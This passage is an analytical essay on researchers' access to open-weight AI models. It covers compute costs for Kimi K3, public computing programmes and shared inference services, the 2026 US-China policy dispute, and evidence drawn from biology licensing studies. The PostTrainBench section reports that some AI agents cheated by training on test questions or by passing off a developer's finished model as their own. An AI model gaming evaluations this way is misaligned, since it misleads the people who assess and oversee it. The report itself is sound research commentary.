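Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to run a model with around 300 billion parameters at 16 bits or to fine-tune all the weights of one with about 30 billion. Nearly all the academic research on R1's training method and on emergent misalignment used models within those limits. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues' count of language-processing papers also suggests that researchers mostly use smaller models.

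The largest open models are no harder to fit on a single machine than they were in mid-2024, but the machine costs more to rent. The largest well-known open-weight model then was Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 810 GB at 16 bits, more than eight H100s can hold. Moonshot's K3 has seven times as many parameters but takes up only about twice as much memory, and it just fits on the best eight-chip machine of 2026. Renting that machine, which has eight B300s, costs four times as much as renting eight H100s.

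### Public computing programmes

NAIRR, the National AI Research Resource, is meant for American researchers who can't afford this. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and announced its first 35 projects that May. Its planners had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. If all of that went to renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would pay for about 18,000 running continuously. The real number would be lower because the plan also covered data, software and staff, but it would still be a large increase on what leading universities had at the time.

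Lambert warned that small grants of computing time would leave nobody able to train a new model. Such grants also rule out studying the largest existing models. Using 32 H100s for one day costs $2,104, the same as using one H100 for 32 days, but only the 32 chips together can run K3 as Moonshot released it. NAIRR could make such studies possible at no extra cost by offering some short allocations of many chips.

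Britain already has a machine that could do this. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with 96 GB of fast memory each. Sixteen chips have slightly less than the 1.56 TB of memory that K3 needs, but a copy spread over 32 would use about 0.6 per cent of the machine. The European Union's AI Factories also give researchers and start-ups time on shared supercomputers.

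### Looking inside a model on shared machines

Researchers can share one copy of a large model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models, which have included Llama 3.1 405B, loaded on shared chips and lets researchers study their internals over the internet. A group at Northeastern University runs NDIF with $9 million from the National Science Foundation.

A researcher uses NDIF in roughly these steps:

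1. She writes a short program on her own computer with NDIF's software library, NNsight. It states which activations to record and which to change. For example, she might add a direction to the activations at layer 40.
2. The library sends these instructions, along with her text, to the server that holds the model.
3. The server runs the text through the model, makes the changes at the right layer and records the values she asked for. It can handle other people's experiments on the same copy, because the instructions never alter the stored weights.
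4. The server sends back only the recorded values.

This works well because the results are tiny compared with the model. In K3, the activations for one token at one layer would be 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. All 93 layers would come to 1.3 megabytes per token. She could do the rest of the analysis on a laptop, including training a classifier to separate true statements from false ones.

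At the November price, keeping one copy of K3 running on eight B300s would cost about $760,000 a year. If 500 researchers shared it, that would be around $1,500 each, less than half the cost of the 40-hour rental in the table. They would have to queue, and the people running the service would decide which models to host and when to replace them. A shared copy also suits experiments that read or edit activations much better than ones that retrain the model, since each retrained version needs its own set of changed weights.

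The technical arrangement is almost the same as the one Casper and colleagues proposed for closed models. Because K3's weights are open, however, a university can host the model and does not need Moonshot's permission to run each experiment or publish the result. Public money makes the hosting affordable.

### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

If findings from small models always held for large ones, there would be little reason to pay to run or train a large model. One well-tested case where they do hold is the choice of training settings. A developer has to choose, for instance, the step size for each adjustment to the weights. The best step size normally changes as the model gets wider, so finding it for a large model is very expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022), at Microsoft and OpenAI, worked out how to rescale a model's starting weights and step sizes so that the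 best settings stay the same at every width. They searched for settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the search cost only 7 per cent as much as the training.

Quantization provides the opposite case. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that ordinary 8-bit rounding did almost no harm to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters but began to fail at around 6.7 billion, because the larger models had a few activations many times bigger than the rest. In the earlier example, if the third number were 9.8 instead of 0.98, the scale would have to be 1.4 instead of 0.14, and the other three numbers would all round to zero. Dettmers's group solved this problem by keeping the few large values at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 8.

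A group that could only run models of one or two billion parameters would have concluded from sound experiments that 8-bit rounding was safe. But size may not be the whole explanation, since researchers at Cohere found in 2023 that the extreme values also depend on how the developer trains the model, and that some large models have hardly any.

Training on bad advice caused emergent misalignment even in tiny models, but training on insecure code did so consistently only in very large ones. Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which findings will carry over from small models to large ones. Researchers can test several sizes of the same model to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same, but a steady trend up to 12 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model with 2.8 trillion.

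K3 also has an unusual design. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text, as most of Olmicro's layers do. A mechanism that researchers found in a small Llama model might therefore be missing from K3 regardless of size. In October 2025, Moonshot released a smaller model with the same kind of attention and 48 billion parameters. It needs 96 GB at 16 bits, so two H100s can run it. If a finding from Llama failed in both Moonshot models, the likely cause would be the design, but if it failed only in K3, the likely cause would be size. Two H100s cost about $920 for a week, so it makes sense to test the smaller model before renting anything larger.

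### AI agents that improve small models

Agents have made it easier to run many experiments on small models. *PostTrainBench* (2026), from researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere, measures how well an AI agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, and must choose its own data and training method. The four base models are open and have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven tests cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means producing correctly formed commands for other software.

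The developers' own post-trained versions of these models averaged 51.1 per cent. Agents generally did worse, though they could do better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's official version scored 67 per cent. The comparison favours the agent, because it only had to raise one score, while Google had to produce a model that was good at many things. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model and presenting it as their own.

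These results date from March 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since. Moonshot ran the benchmark on K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, using Nvidia's H20, which does 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a seventh of the H100's speed. It took the scores for GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from official runs on H100s. The comparison is uneven because K3 could do much less training in ten hours than those three could.

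One ten-hour run costs about $27 in chip rental. Testing an agent once on every combination of model and test takes 280 hours, or about $770, plus the agent's API fees. A university group can afford that. The group needs open weights for the small model, since the agent has to change them, but it can use a closed model as the agent. Either a better closed agent or a better small open model would help this kind of research more than the release of another model as large as K3.

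Moonshot also says that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up its chip software. This may have advanced AI research, but it happened inside the company before anyone else had the weights, so releasing them played no part in it.

### Where weights are enough and where money is

A university that already has an eight-chip machine mostly needs good weights to do research on models with up to about 30 billion parameters. It can fine-tune these models, study their internals and check other people's results at very little cost. The release of K3 did almost nothing directly for researchers working at this scale. They would gain more from a new family of small models with published training data, or from K3's developers explaining their methods.

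Other work is limited by computing power, and having more models to download would not change that. Yang's group and EleutherAI, when it built Pythia, trained their models from scratch and didn't need anyone else's weights. More downloadable models would not help researchers who use a model as a tool either, because they need money for an API.

A few questions require both a very large open model and the machines to run it. Dettmers's group needed the weights of large models, and enough memory to load them, to find where 8-bit rounding fails. Researchers will need the same to study any behaviour that appears only in models as capable as K3. Without public computing programmes, the people best placed to study K3's internals are at companies with plenty of chips. Some of these companies compete with Moonshot and have little reason to publish what they find.

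One hundred hours of LoRA training on K3 costs $17,360. A funding agency could instead spend that money on about 6,300 H100 hours, enough for more than 600 runs as long as those in *PostTrainBench*. For most projects, the small runs are the better use of the money. The large model is worth paying for when a group has found something important in several small models and needs to know whether it still holds in the largest ones.

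## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived an argument inside the US government over whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open-weight models. The argument was mostly about business and national security. Some people cited research as a reason not to restrict open models, but officials had little idea how much research was at stake, because no agency had answered the questions NTIA left open in 2024.

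### The measures Washington considered

The administration had discussed restrictions before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology;
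- an official advisory on the threats from Chinese laboratories, which would have put companies off using their models;
- an executive order letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- Commerce Department rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3 gave their opponents a new reason to act.

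The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the New York Times' reporting on what followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated for weeks with Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, about how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

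The table gives the likely effects on research. Much would depend on the wording of each rule.

| Measure | Likely effect on American researchers |
|---|---|
| Entity List or sanctions | Joint work with the developer becomes risky, and university lawyers may advise against new downloads |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developers | Little change for small models; the largest may become hard to rent |
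| Security guarantee and liability for hosts | Fewer companies offer Chinese models; groups with their own chips carry on |
| Official warning | No legal barrier, but cautious universities and funders avoid Chinese models |

Restrictions on hosting would harm research on K3 most, because few universities can run it on their own machines. They would do almost no harm to research on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits on one chip. This difference could also make the restrictions easier to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. The machines needed to run very large models are an obvious candidate.

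The government could also discourage use without a ban. One of Axios' sources described a slower campaign of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure. Its effect on research would be very hard to measure, because nobody records the projects that university lawyers persuade research groups not to pursue.

### The letter of 24 July and the retreat

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, a group of companies issued an open letter, hosted on Microsoft's website. More than 250 organisations had signed it by August. The signatories argued that open weights let universities and start-ups build on advanced models without training their own. They asked the government for more computing power for researchers, as well as shared datasets and evaluation tools, and urged it not to impose "premature restrictions".

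The letter doesn't mention China, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models. This may explain why OpenAI signed. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework rather than a case against openness. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, declined to comment.

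Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, and Hugging Face hosts the files. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from closed models, and both planned to sell shares to the public. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. EleutherAI and Lambert's publication Interconnects also signed, but no university did, so the case for academic research came mainly from companies.

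After the outcry, the administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive, but it kept the option of punishing individual developers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials defended open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did such copying covertly and on an industrial scale.

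The government also finished a voluntary framework for testing the cyber capabilities of new models before release. It did not publish the framework, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it covers only closed models. Tech Brew suggests that reviewing open models would be rather pointless because users can strip their safeguards, and that an exemption might encourage American companies to release more of them. The first reason is weak, because testing what a model can do matters more when nobody can take the release back. In a separate joint evaluation of K3, government testers at the UK's AISI and the American CAISI found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other leading models.

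### Beijing's draft export controls

The Chinese government was having a similar debate. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026). Hacking was one of the worries, as it had been in Washington. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea with the controls the US Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's latest models in June and soon lifted.

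On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. The controls would therefore restrict the access that interpretability researchers need, while ordinary customers could still use the models.

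The details come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as reported by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The controls would apply to a large model that meets any of three criteria:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

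K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size limit but may well fall below the computation limit of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. With 104 billion weights in use, K3 would reach the computation limit only after about 160 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 2,400 trillion, far more than developers use. The small models that most researchers work with are far below both limits.

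A separate rule in the draft would ban exports of models trained on what the government calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Depending on how officials define these terms, developers might become even more reluctant to disclose their training data.

In its current form, the draft would automatically license open-source technology and would not cover anything already public. The CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission to release models openly. Z.AI released the GLM-5.3 weights while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, on 4 November.

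But the government can later stop issuing automatic licences. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was showing that it could cut off the supply but was not yet doing so. She thought a cut-off would badly hurt research institutions abroad. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had predicted two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable.

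China also has reasons to keep releasing models. Its developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes open release as a way to compensate, because programmers around the world improve the models for free. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, though the Asia Society doubted that this would last. The most likely outcome is probably that Chinese developers keep their smaller models open but not their strongest ones.

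Companies can create that split without any rule. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed, while publishing many smaller ones. Most researchers would lose more if Alibaba stopped publishing the small Qwen models than if it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

The comment period on the Chinese draft ended on 15 November. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers in Washington to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). So American researchers still had that access, but the companies that wanted to keep it thought they could lose it.

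### Saved copies and future releases

Neither government can delete models that researchers have already downloaded. If China banned new releases, every group with a copy of Qwen2.5 could continue its experiments, and people could keep sharing the file. An American law could make it illegal to use a saved copy, but Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights.

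The larger risk to existing models is that they become hard to find. If Hugging Face had to remove Qwen, new students and groups trying to check old results would depend on whoever had kept a copy. Public archives could prevent this very cheaply, because K3's whole download fits on a two-terabyte drive and a 7-billion-parameter model takes up less than a hundredth of that.

If new releases stopped, studies of known mechanisms would continue almost unaffected for years, but groups that build new systems would fall behind within months. Research on behaviour that first appears in more capable models would suffer most, because none of the models already downloaded show that behaviour.

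### How much research depends on Chinese models

DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the worldwide use of open weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. But popularity is a poor measure of how much research depends on a model, because one laboratory's automated system can download the same file hundreds of times. Counts of derivative models are also misleading, since they include every compressed copy, such as the two small versions of K3 that qtum uploaded, along with models that took real research to make. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to find out in detail how people use the models.

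Published papers are better evidence. Dunivin counted papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family. Of these, 44 per cent used open-weight models, and half of that group used Qwen, or about 22 per cent of the total. Qwen's share outside China is probably lower, because researchers at Chinese institutions chose open-weight models more often.

Many of the studies described earlier used Qwen. Hugging Face's reconstruction of R1, the Stanford-led s1 project and DeepCoder all started from Qwen models or a Qwen model distilled from another model, as did much of the work on emergent misalignment. But these studies didn't necessarily need Qwen. Vetter's group found the same kind of features in Google's Gemma, and Turner's group could probably have trained its tiny adapters on a Llama model.

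Governments also depend on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. More than half therefore rely at least partly on open weights, though not necessarily Chinese ones.

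Researchers who lost access to small Chinese models would have reasonable substitutes. Olmo, Gemma, Llama, Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss would support most work on mechanisms and training methods. In July, Axios described American alternatives to the most capable Chinese models as "limited at best", but Amazon's Ergo has since improved the options. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was on 3 December, so a complete ban on Chinese models would have set back the best available open-weight model by about that long. This moderate loss would grow if Amazon stopped publishing weights, because American researchers would then have no close replacement.

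Losing any country's models would also leave researchers with fewer independent model families, making it harder to catch results that depend on one family. Some striking results turned out to depend on Qwen, and researchers discovered this only because they could repeat the experiments on Llama and Olmo.

### Accusations of copying

The dispute over distillation began before K3's launch. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. After the launch, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

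If the accusation against Moonshot is right, part of K3's value to researchers comes from work that Anthropic paid for. Some of the benefits credited to open weights would then be ones that Anthropic never agreed to provide. Blocking distillation might leave future open models further behind.

However, restricting open weights would be an indirect remedy, because the copying takes place through the closed model's API, and a company that kept its own model private could do the same. Critics can reply that open release makes the damage worse by making the copied abilities free to everyone, including the original developer's customers. Sanctions on the company would reduce its reward for copying. But an article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls would make Chinese companies more dependent on their government's resources, and so more willing to serve its priorities.

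The definition of improper distillation matters a great deal to academics. Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to "large-scale, covert" copying. The signatories of the July letter made a similar distinction. A rule against fraudulent accounts would hardly affect universities, but one based on the number of answers collected could cover legitimate projects, such as the one in CSET's sample that collected more than a million ratings and comments from GPT-4.

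### Participation, scrutiny, misuse and investment

The evidence is mixed on whether openness brings more people into research, as its supporters expect. Open weights let university groups run experiments that a closed model's API would not allow, but Dong and colleagues found that use was most concentrated among the largest open models. Participation in research on a model like K3 depends as much on access to chips as to weights.

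The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly right. Software users can protect themselves from a security hole by installing the fixed version, but a user who wants a dangerous open-weight model can keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one. The Centre for Future Generations makes this distinction too. Scrutiny is still valuable for research, because what outsiders learn about one model can help developers build the next, but it does much less to protect people from models already in circulation.

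Critics therefore worry most about misuse that nobody can reverse, a risk the July letter concedes. The US government could place controls on Anthropic's models in June and then lift them because the weights had never left the company. It could not have done that with K3. Supporters can fairly answer that defenders also need capable models, and that a release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public. This answer is convincing for a model that resembles older ones, but not for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 paper, takes a middle position, recommending tiered release alongside technical safeguards. Tiered release could serve researchers quite well if they were among the first to get access.

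The effect on investment is the least certain. CSET warned in 2024 that free models could leave closed developers with less money for expensive research. The letter's signatories expect the opposite, because competition pushes companies to improve. Both effects are plausible and can occur together, since a closed developer may spend more to stay ahead while earning less from last year's model. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. That would threaten the companies' position, but it is not yet evidence that they have cut their research.

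Low prices may also make users dependent on the supplier. Another Lawfare article compares China's open models with its telecoms equipment, which Ethiopia adopted cheaply. Ethiopia then needed years to regain its bargaining power. A university is in a stronger position than a country with a foreign telephone network because it can run saved weights without the developer's help, but it still depends on the developer for the next model.

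### Whose research counts

Many of these arguments depend on who benefits. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, warned that rival states could learn about architecture and training from American open models and use the models in military and intelligence work. Leading laboratories had already built models of similar ability on Llama 2's design. NTIA concluded that it was unknown how much open models helped rivals' military and intelligence research. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, also from 2024, pointed out that openness may help the American military as well.

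By 2026 the situation had partly reversed. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so limiting American releases would have withheld relatively little from Chinese laboratories. Limiting Chinese models in the United States would have taken K3 away from American researchers while their Chinese competitors kept it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, however, thinks openness gives China a lasting advantage. *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026) reports that the commission expects cheap models to spread through Chinese factories and generate valuable industrial data.

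The benefit of an open model depends on whose gains are counted, and how. Suppose a new model saves American groups 100 months of work, Chinese groups 60 and everyone else 40. Someone who values scientific progress anywhere counts a benefit of 200 months. An agency that counts only American research gets 100. An official who treats each month China gains as a month lost gets 100 − 60 = 40. If the model instead saved Chinese groups 120 months, the official would get −20 and oppose the release, even though the global benefit would rise to 260.

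The s1 project, which trained an Alibaba model on answers from a Google model, is a real example of the same problem. It was successful American academic research that improved a Chinese company's product for free, and it also distilled a closed American model on a small scale. An official could count it as a benefit, a harm, or both.

Foreign safety research also benefits the United States, so an estimate that subtracts all foreign research would wrongly count it as a loss. If a Chinese group uses an American open model to find a better way of detecting emergent misalignment, American developers can use the method too, and Americans are safer if Chinese developers adopt it. The American and Chinese governments already treat some of these risks as shared, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents.

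## How a government could measure the effect: lessons from engineered mice and the human genome

To compare American and Chinese gains from open-weight models, an official first needs an estimate of how much work the models save their users. No government has one. Economists have made similar estimates in biology, where some research materials suddenly became easier to use while comparable materials did not.

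### The mouse agreements

In the 1980s, biologists learned to engineer mice with chosen genetic changes. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of these methods. One produced Oncomice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, switches off a gene in particular tissues. Scientists who wanted to use these mice legally had to report their progress to DuPont every year, accept limits on sharing the mice with colleagues, and promise DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial application. They could instead create a new kind of mouse, but that took at least 18 months.

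The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, negotiated agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Oncomice a year later. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that after that, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on that method but never enforced it.

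*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) uses the agreements to measure what openness adds. It covers 2,171 mice that scientists first described in articles between 1987 and 1998, including 130 Cre-lox mice or Oncomice. For each year up to 2006, it counts the new articles that cited each mouse's original article. Biologists customarily cite that article whenever they use the mouse, so the citations are a reasonable record of use.

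### How difference-in-differences works

Citations to DuPont's mice might have risen without the agreements, because mouse genetics was growing quickly. Difference-in-differences allows for this by subtracting the change in an unaffected group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose the affected mice averaged 10 citations a year before an agreement and 15 afterwards, while the unaffected mice went from 20 to 24. The affected mice gained 5 and the unaffected mice gained 4, so the estimated effect is the difference, 1 citation a year.

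This assumes that both groups of mice would otherwise have gained the same number of citations. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the affected mice would have gone from 10 to 12 citations a year, since the others grew by 20 per cent. The estimated effect is 3 citations a year, or 25 per cent. Murray's team compared percentages, which makes sense when some mice are cited far more than others. Anyone using the method should choose between the two assumptions before seeing the results, because the choice can triple the estimate.

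Either way, the method assumes that, without the change, the affected group would have followed the same trend as the unaffected one. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. Murray's group found no sign that citations to DuPont's mice had been rising faster before the agreements, although 130 mice were too few for precise yearly estimates. The timing of the agreements also came largely as a surprise, so few scientists would have delayed projects to wait for them.

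The method can exaggerate the effect if people switch from one group to the other. If ten projects that would have used knock-out mice use Cre-lox mice instead, the affected group gains ten projects and the unaffected group loses ten, so the formula gives an effect of twenty even though the total number of projects is unchanged. Some of the apparent gain from the mouse agreements may be due to this kind of switching. The same problem would arise with open models, since a team that starts using a new Llama has often just stopped using an old Qwen.

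### More research, and different researchers

In the working-paper version of the study, articles on the affected mice gained 30 per cent more citations a year than expected. That figure excludes the year of each agreement and the following year, because new experiments take time to publish. The effect was 22 per cent in the next three years and 43 per cent after that. An official who assessed an open model a year after its release could therefore miss most of its benefit.

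The extra work came mainly from newcomers. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while those from earlier users rose by about 13 per cent, which could be due to chance. Subject keywords never before linked to the mouse became 26 per cent more common, while familiar keywords did not. Murray and colleagues also found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which it might have done if inventors expected smaller rewards.

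The two agreements had different effects, which is the part of the study most relevant to AI licences. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, had been distributing Oncomice since 1992 in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mostly removed a legal threat. Citations in applied journals rose by 57 per cent, with no significant change in basic science. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. After the 1998 agreement, citations in basic science journals rose by 120 per cent, while those in applied journals did not change. The sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice, so the 120 per cent figure is very uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. Publishing a model's weights is like the Cre-lox agreement, and relaxing the licence on weights that people already have is more like the Oncomice agreement, so a government should measure the two separately.

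### The genes that Celera held

Celera, a private company, competed with the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project posted its data within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 and then used contracts to restrict the use of genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could view the data for free and use it for non-commercial research, but universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory with full access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence. By 2003, the public project had sequenced all of these genes again, so Celera's restrictions no longer mattered.

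*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2010) measured research on the 1,682 genes, out of 27,882 known, that Celera had held. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0 per cent of Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

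This comparison is unfair to Celera. The public project chose to start with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. Scientists had written fewer papers about Celera's genes even before anyone sequenced them. Williams therefore used two other comparisons.

In one analysis, she followed the same genes over time. A gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera held it than it would have had otherwise, a drop equal to about 45 per cent of the average for all genes. Because she compared each gene with itself, differences in medical importance between genes could not distort the result.

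In the other, she compared Celera genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and there was no sign in the earlier literature that the project had chosen the more valuable genes first. Once both groups were free to use, they attracted similar numbers of papers each year. But the genes that Celera had held for longer were still less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, and they remained about a year behind until the data ended in 2009.

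Across the different comparisons, Williams put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of later research and product development. Measuring diagnostic tests as well as papers was a good safeguard. If companies had done more of the work on Celera's genes and published less of it, papers would have fallen without any loss of research, but that would not explain why there were also fewer tests. A count of AI papers would likewise miss the large amount of research that companies do on open models and never publish.

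Williams did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and earlier sequencing may have been worth more than the research that Celera's contracts prevented. Closed AI developers can make a similar argument. A study that compares existing open and closed models cannot show whether anyone would have built the closed ones without the prospect of profit.

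### Why gene patents had no such effect

A later study of gene patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), found that on average the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment. The simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes was misleading in the opposite direction here, because patented genes had already looked more valuable before anyone patented them.

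They dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, because somebody had thought both worth patenting. Second, they used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. Whether an application goes to a strict examiner has little to do with how promising the gene is, so differences in later research between genes assigned to strict and lenient examiners should come from the patents.

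The contrast with Celera may be due to access. An inventor has to disclose a gene's sequence to patent it, so other scientists can read it, and many academics largely ignore patents when planning experiments. Celera controlled the data itself and barred customers from sharing it. If that explanation is right, keeping a model's weights private should hold back research considerably more than publishing them under a restrictive licence. Neither study proves this for AI, and biology had nothing quite like a commercial API.

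### First attempts with AI models

Economists have hardly begun to apply these methods to open-weight models. Publication records matched with data from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, show that people who work on language models did significantly more research-related work after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. The increase is encouraging but hard to attribute to LLaMA, because ChatGPT had come out three months earlier and GPT-4 followed within three weeks, so interest in language models would have surged anyway. A convincing study would compare them with researchers who were just as excited by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but had no use for LLaMA's weights.

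Comparing open models with closed ones raises the same selection problem as studying Celera's genes. Across major releases, a model that beat the best existing open one by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Open models may therefore lead to less research than closed ones just because they are weaker. They may also lead to more because they are cheap.

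*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) is a more recent attempt to separate the effect of openness from other differences between open and closed models. It examines how bond yields moved around model releases and finds that they reacted differently to open and closed ones. The paper then repeats the comparison after dividing the releases by quality, distance from the frontier and country. None of these consistently explained the difference, though the paper acknowledges that some other feature of the releases might. Bond yields reflect what investors expect of the whole economy, so they are very weak evidence about research.

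### Comparing research topics before and after a release

A government could begin by comparing research topics that need model weights with topics that don't. The first group could start with the seven uses that Miller and colleagues identified, excluding projects like FlashAttention that didn't need trained weights. The second group could include studies of how people use chatbots and tests that require only a model's answers. Analysts would count the papers on each topic in the years before and after a major release.

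*Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) is a useful model for the design of such a study. It estimates how much sooner people could read NIH-funded articles because of an NIH rule against delaying free access to them. The paper compares these articles with others published in the same journal and month, which removes many differences between fields. It also repeats the calculation for 2024 and 2025, when no effect should appear. An AI study could likewise compare papers from the same conference and repeat its calculation for a year without an important release.

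The NIH paper estimates uncertainty by resampling whole journals rather than single articles, because articles in the same journal tend to change together. Papers on the same AI topic also tend to change together, since a sudden fashion for one topic can affect hundreds of them at once. A study of 10,000 papers on 20 topics therefore has much less information than a study of 10,000 independent papers would.

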